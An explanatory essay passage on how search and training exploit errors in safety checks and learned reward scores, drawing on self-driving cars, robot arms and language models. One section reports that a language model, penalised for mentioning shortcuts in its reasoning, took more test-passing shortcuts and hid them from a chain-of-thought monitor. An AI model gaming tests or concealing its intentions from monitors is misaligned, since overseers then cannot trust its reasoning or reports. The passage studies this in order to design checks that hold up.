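Engineers could settle the question for a particular car by measuring the share of module A's misses that module B also misses. If they collected 300 of A's misses at random and B caught them all, they could be 95% confident that B misses fewer than 1% of such cases. With A missing one in 1,000 dangerous paths, both modules would then miss fewer than one in 100,000. Confirming the one in a million that independence predicts would take about 3,000 of A's misses, which would require testing roughly three million dangerous paths.

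A danger that both checks miss triggers no alarm, so engineers need other evidence to find it, such as collisions, near misses, human review of randomly chosen drives, or simulations in which they know where everything is. For some questions, contradictions can reveal shared errors without anyone checking which statement is true. If two models both accept "61 is larger than 72" and "61 is smaller than 72", they share an error. Gorbett and colleagues use such cases to calculate a minimum rate of shared error, but the method can't detect consistent errors, such as accepting the false statement and rejecting the true one.

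Even joint testing isn't enough to establish extreme reliability. US aviation rules have been read as allowing critical systems at most one failure in a billion hours. Two programs that each fail once in about 32,000 hours would meet that limit if they failed independently, but confirming directly that they meet it would take about three billion hours of testing without a joint failure. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in this range, and that the other arguments for it are too weak for engineers to take it for granted.

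Driving companies could publish much more than they do. A useful report would state how many dangerous paths the planner proposed, how many of those the safety layer approved, and how both numbers changed at night or in heavy rain. For a system with three or more layers, it would also state how often all of them failed together.

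## Whether constraints can be specified and withstand optimisation

Even if two checks never fail together, they can't protect a car from a danger that neither covers. Checks that did well in testing can also fail in use, because a planner that compares many options tends to find the ones they misjudge.

### Missing constraints and excessive ones

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But Uber's engineers hadn't designed the software to consider pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and it never predicted her path correctly. The safety operator also wasn't watching the road. Missing constraints belong to the leftover term in Mobileye's bound.

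The engineers had also made the car wait one second before emergency braking because they were worried about false alarms, but the delay applied even when the danger was real.

Every check that works with uncertain information involves this trade-off. Suppose a path is dangerous with probability p. Blocking a harmless path costs B, and allowing a dangerous one costs M. Blocking is the better choice when p·M > (1 − p)·B, or

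p > B / (B + M)

If missing a danger is 1,000 times as bad as stopping needlessly, the car should block any path with a risk above about 0.1%. For paths right at that threshold, it will stop about 1,000 times for every real danger. Engineers can raise the threshold to reduce needless stops, but the car will then miss more dangers, so reducing both kinds of error requires better information.

A single check can be both too strict and too lax. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied a simulated robot arm that had to move household objects without touching obstacles or a person's hand. A learned model proposed several short movements, and a simulator predicted the result of each. The researchers added random errors, typically about 10 centimeters along each axis, to the predicted positions of the objects. They then applied a safety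 filter that discarded every movement predicted to break a rule.

With five candidate movements per decision, the filter rejected all five at 268 decisions, leaving the robot with no approved movement. At another 95 decisions, it approved a movement that broke a rule. The researchers didn't test whether stopping would have been safe at the 268 decisions, and some of the rejected movements may have been dangerous. Still, a stricter filter would have left the robot without an approved movement more often, and a looser one would have approved more unsafe movements.

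### How search finds a check's mistakes

Raising the number of candidates to 75 meant that the filter always approved at least one, but it also increased the number of unsafe approvals from 95 to 161.

Suppose a check misses one unsafe option in 1,000, and a planner tries 1,000 unsafe options that all look more attractive than the safe ones. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is

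1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%

The check is as accurate as before, but the planner gives it many more chances to fail:

| Unsafe options tried | Check misses 1 in 1,000 | Check misses 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 10,000 | 99.995% | 9.5% |

The planner doesn't have to be trying to fool the check. It only has to pick the most attractive option that passes.

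Misses often aren't independent. If a check fails because a camera can't pick out a white trailer against a bright sky, all 1,000 paths toward the trailer will pass. If every miss came from a cause like this, affecting one scene in 1,000, the chance of an unsafe choice would stay at 0.1% no matter how many paths the planner tried. Correlation between misses makes a second check less useful, but it also limits how much a wider search can raise the risk. Real checks probably fall between fully independent and fully correlated misses.

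Khattar and colleagues' robot does too. Some of its 66 additional unsafe approvals may come from the 268 decisions at which the filter had previously approved nothing. But in two other experiments, the simulator was inaccurate about how strongly the arm would respond to commands, and the number of unsafe movements it predicted to be safe also rose with more candidates, from 17 to 50 in one experiment and from 16 to 42 in the other.

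The researchers also let the robot complete its tasks using a weighted sum that counted safety and progress equally. These are the averages over 60 tasks, with the three kinds of simulator error combined:

| Simulator used for checking | Candidates | Completed safely | Broke a rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| With errors | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

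Searching with a faulty check was therefore still better than not searching, but the errors eliminated about four-fifths of the reduction in broken rules. In some tasks, a wider search made results worse. In the hardest tasks near a person, with a simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, going from 30 to 75 candidates reduced safe completion from 77% to 64%. The researchers chose this group after seeing the results, so it shows that a wider search can reduce safe completion, but not how often it does.

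### Learned scores under pressure

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) had already measured a similar rise and fall in language models. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the "true" quality of any answer cheaply. They trained smaller reward models to imitate it. They then had a language model write n answers to each question and used a small reward model to select the one it scored highest.

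Let d measure how far this selection moves the output from the language model's usual answers, where d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n. The true quality followed

R = d·(α − β·d)

Here α and β depend on the reward model. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, quality peaks at 1.00 with about 147 answers, then falls to 0.95 with 1,000 and 0.66 with 60,000. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. With reinforcement learning, quality rose and fell in a similar way but followed a slightly different formula.

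Random error explains part of the gap between the learned score and true quality. Suppose true quality and the error are independent, follow bell curves, and vary by the same amount. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better than average, and the other 2 points are error. But random error alone would only slow the improvement in true quality, not reverse it, so Gao and colleagues conclude that the decline must have another cause. One possibility is that strong selection favours unusual answers that the reward model never learned to score accurately.

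Larger reward models and more training data helped. A larger language model didn't exploit the reward model noticeably more than a smaller one. This is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that more capable planners will defeat their checks, but the main comparison covered only two language model sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion weights.

When a model is trained on several learned scores, the point where each stops being useful can depend on the others. In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained a small language model to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and another measured whether the two replies had the same intent, such as asking a question. The overall quality of the replies fell once either score passed a certain value. Because the scores were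 correlated, the best pair of values differed from the best values for each score alone.

The researchers therefore set a target for each score and let training adjust the weights to hold both scores there. This gave better replies than maximizing a fixed weighted sum, and quality held up better when training lasted three times as long. Setting the targets 10% too low or too high made the results worse. Finding the right targets required some access to the true measure of quality, which in this experiment was an average of other automatic scores rather than human ratings.

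Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, found a much larger effect in simulated robots. Their planner took a plan from a controller trained by imitation, generated 256 variations, and rated them with a network trained on people's comparisons of short clips. The imitation controller opened a drawer in all ten runs. When the planner searched hard for highly rated plans, it failed in all 20 runs, and its true score was 76% lower. The arm pulled about 10 centimeters in front of the handle without touching it. The same planner did better than the imitation controller when it used the true score instead of the learned one, so the ratings caused the failure.

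An ordinary accuracy test did not reveal the problem. The network matched people's judgements on 97% of comparisons held out from training, the highest figure for any scorer in the study. Another network, trained on 500 simulated comparisons, got 88% right, but its ratings of the planner's own proposals correlated at only 0.07 with their true value. Engineers could make the same mistake by testing a safety check only on typical driving. They also need to test it on the paths a planner would choose when using that check.

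### When the check becomes part of training

Training can put the same pressure on a check as search does. Suppose a language model gets a reward b for passing a programming test with a shortcut, such as code that handles only the test cases. A monitor reads the model's written reasoning and subtracts a penalty λ if the reasoning mentions a shortcut. If the model can't solve the problem honestly, its options are:

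| Behavior | Reward |
|---|---|
| No shortcut, fails the test | 0 |
| Shortcut, mentioned in the reasoning | b − λ |
| Shortcut, not mentioned | b |

A penalty larger than b makes honesty better than an open shortcut, but the silent shortcut still earns the most.

In October 2026, Google reported a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The run was small and didn't produce a model for release. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% less common in the model's reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

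If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention in its reasoning would have risen from about 11 to 46, while the number it discussed openly would have fallen from about 89 to 80. Anyone relying on the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement even though the model was taking more shortcuts. In a comparable run without the penalty on its reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less.

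OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* (2025) reported that a small amount of training against a monitor made models more capable and better behaved, but too much led them to hide their intentions while still taking shortcuts. It is hard to know when to stop, because the reasoning looks clean whether a model has learned to behave well or to hide its intentions.

A car's safety layer can have the same problem if the learned controller retrains on the layer's interventions, as in Phan and colleagues' design. The controller can then trigger fewer interventions by driving more safely, or by moving toward dangers the layer doesn't detect. A drop in interventions is therefore weak evidence of safety unless someone also counts the dangers the layer missed.

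A check may stop working even if it is kept out of training. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can each increase a model's control over what its reasoning contains. OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

### Making checks harder to exploit

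Safety margins work well against small measurement errors. Suppose a check estimates each path's clearance with a typical error of 10 centimeters, and the errors follow a bell curve and are independent for each path. A path that would overlap an obstacle by 10 centimeters passes about 16% of the time. If the check requires an extra 30 centimeters of clearance, that path passes about three times in 100,000, so among 1,000 such paths there is about a 3% chance that at least one passes. Adding another 15 centimeters to the margin keeps that chance to about 2% even for a million such paths.

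However, no margin helps if the detector leaves the obstacle out altogether, and a narrow street may not have 45 centimeters to spare.

Engineers can instead make a check stricter where it is less certain. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) does this for language models by training a second network to predict how the reward model processes typical answers. When the prediction is poor, the answer is probably unfamiliar, so the method lowers its score. On school mathematics problems, accuracy kept rising as the number of answers to choose from increased, whereas with ordinary selection it rose and then fell.

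Bakshi and Bose estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among five scoring networks. Subtracting this estimate raised the drawer score from 504 to 801 when the networks learned from simulated comparisons. When they learned from human comparisons, the robot still opened the drawer in only one run out of ten. The networks learned from the same comparisons and shared the same mistakes, so their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

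Another defense is to search less. Bakshi and Bose prove a limit on how misleading a search can be. If a scorer's errors have a standard deviation σ across N plans, and the planner divides its choice equally among the k best-rated ones, the true improvement can fall short of the predicted one by at most

σ · √(N/k − 1)

That is about 16σ for the single best of 256 plans, but only 1.7σ for the best 64. Their most cautious planner uses this kind of limit, with an error estimate from 100 comparisons of its own proposals. It opened the drawer in all 50 runs but scored 840, while the imitation controller scored 898 without using search or the scorer.

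Improving the scorer where the planner would use it helped most. The planner scored 975, better than the imitation controller, when half of the 500 simulated comparisons came from its own attempts and it also subtracted the networks' disagreement. This required no more labelling than before.

Khattar and colleagues tried a softer selection method that picks candidates at random but favors those with high scores. With the simulator that exaggerated the arm's response, this reduced the share of runs with a broken rule from 9.5% to 7.2%. Adjusting the weights on safety and progress was less reliable. When the object positions were wrong, the fitted weight on safety was zero, apparently because the safety score was so unreliable, and broken rules became slightly more common.

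Limited search has worked well in driving. *Test-Time Trajectory Optimization for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Zablocki and colleagues, 2026) presents TOAD, a method that searches near an end-to-end planner's chosen path for one that a learned scorer rates more highly. A penalty for moving away from the original path keeps the search close to cases the scorer can evaluate. TOAD improved all seven planners tested. On the hard NAVSIM test, the weakest planner's score rose from 34.7 to 49.8, and the strongest planner's rose from 54.6 to 56.3.

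But when the team used scorers that had learned to rate only a fixed list of paths, searching gave worse results than not searching, even though the scorers ranked those paths well. TOAD's scorer also learned from measures of safety, progress and comfort like those NAVSIM uses, so part of the improvement may not carry over to a different measure of good driving.

Finally, developers can reserve one check for testing and never train or search against it. This should work best if the reserved check uses different information. Bakshi and Bose found a similar effect on a small scale. They trained a scorer on one person's comparisons, and the planner then used further comparisons to decide how hard to search. The planner opened the drawer in all ten runs when someone else supplied the further comparisons, but in only five of ten when the same person did, because it relied too heavily on the scorer.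 Even a reserved check loses its independence if developers keep revising the system until it passes.

### Whether end-to-end models escape

An end-to-end model that outputs one action doesn't search a list of candidate actions while it drives, so it can't find errors in a constraint check that way. Developers also don't have to write down every constraint, because the model can learn people's values from their driving. But developers still have to specify the training objective, and a reward can be as incomplete as a list of constraints.

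The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied methods that instead train a language model directly on people's comparisons. Answer quality still rose and then fell as training moved the model further from its starting point, and the formula Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning fitted the results well.

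An end-to-end model does much of its search during training, when it may try millions of actions against the same reward. Developers then have a chance to find the reward errors it exploits before they release it, whereas a planner that searches on the road can find a new error to exploit in any scene. But correcting a flawed reward means retraining the end-to-end model.

Many end-to-end driving systems also search at run time. *CLOVER* (2026) notes that they often propose several paths and pick one with a learned scorer, and that a planner that simply maximizes this score can exploit the scorer's errors. These systems therefore face both problems.

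### Varying only the search

Researchers could measure how well a car's checks withstand selection by varying the number of candidate paths, for example from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000, while keeping the planner and the checks fixed. They would need to identify dangerous paths independently, for example with a simulator that records the true position of every object. For each number of candidates, they should report how often the chosen path is dangerous but passes the checks, and how often no path passes.

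Khattar and colleagues did this for a robot arm, and their comparison with an accurate check is worth copying. If driving gets worse even with an accurate check, the problem is in the constraints or the planner. If it gets worse only with the check the system actually uses, the search is exploiting that check's mistakes.

The test needs many scenes if failures are rare. Suppose the checks approve a dangerous path in 1 of every 10,000 decisions with ten candidates, and in 2 of every 10,000 with 1,000 candidates. Detecting that difference with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level would take about 235,000 independent decisions for each number of candidates. Using the same saved scenes for both could reduce that number, but researchers would also need closed-loop tests, because a wider search can lead the car into situations that the saved scenes don't contain.
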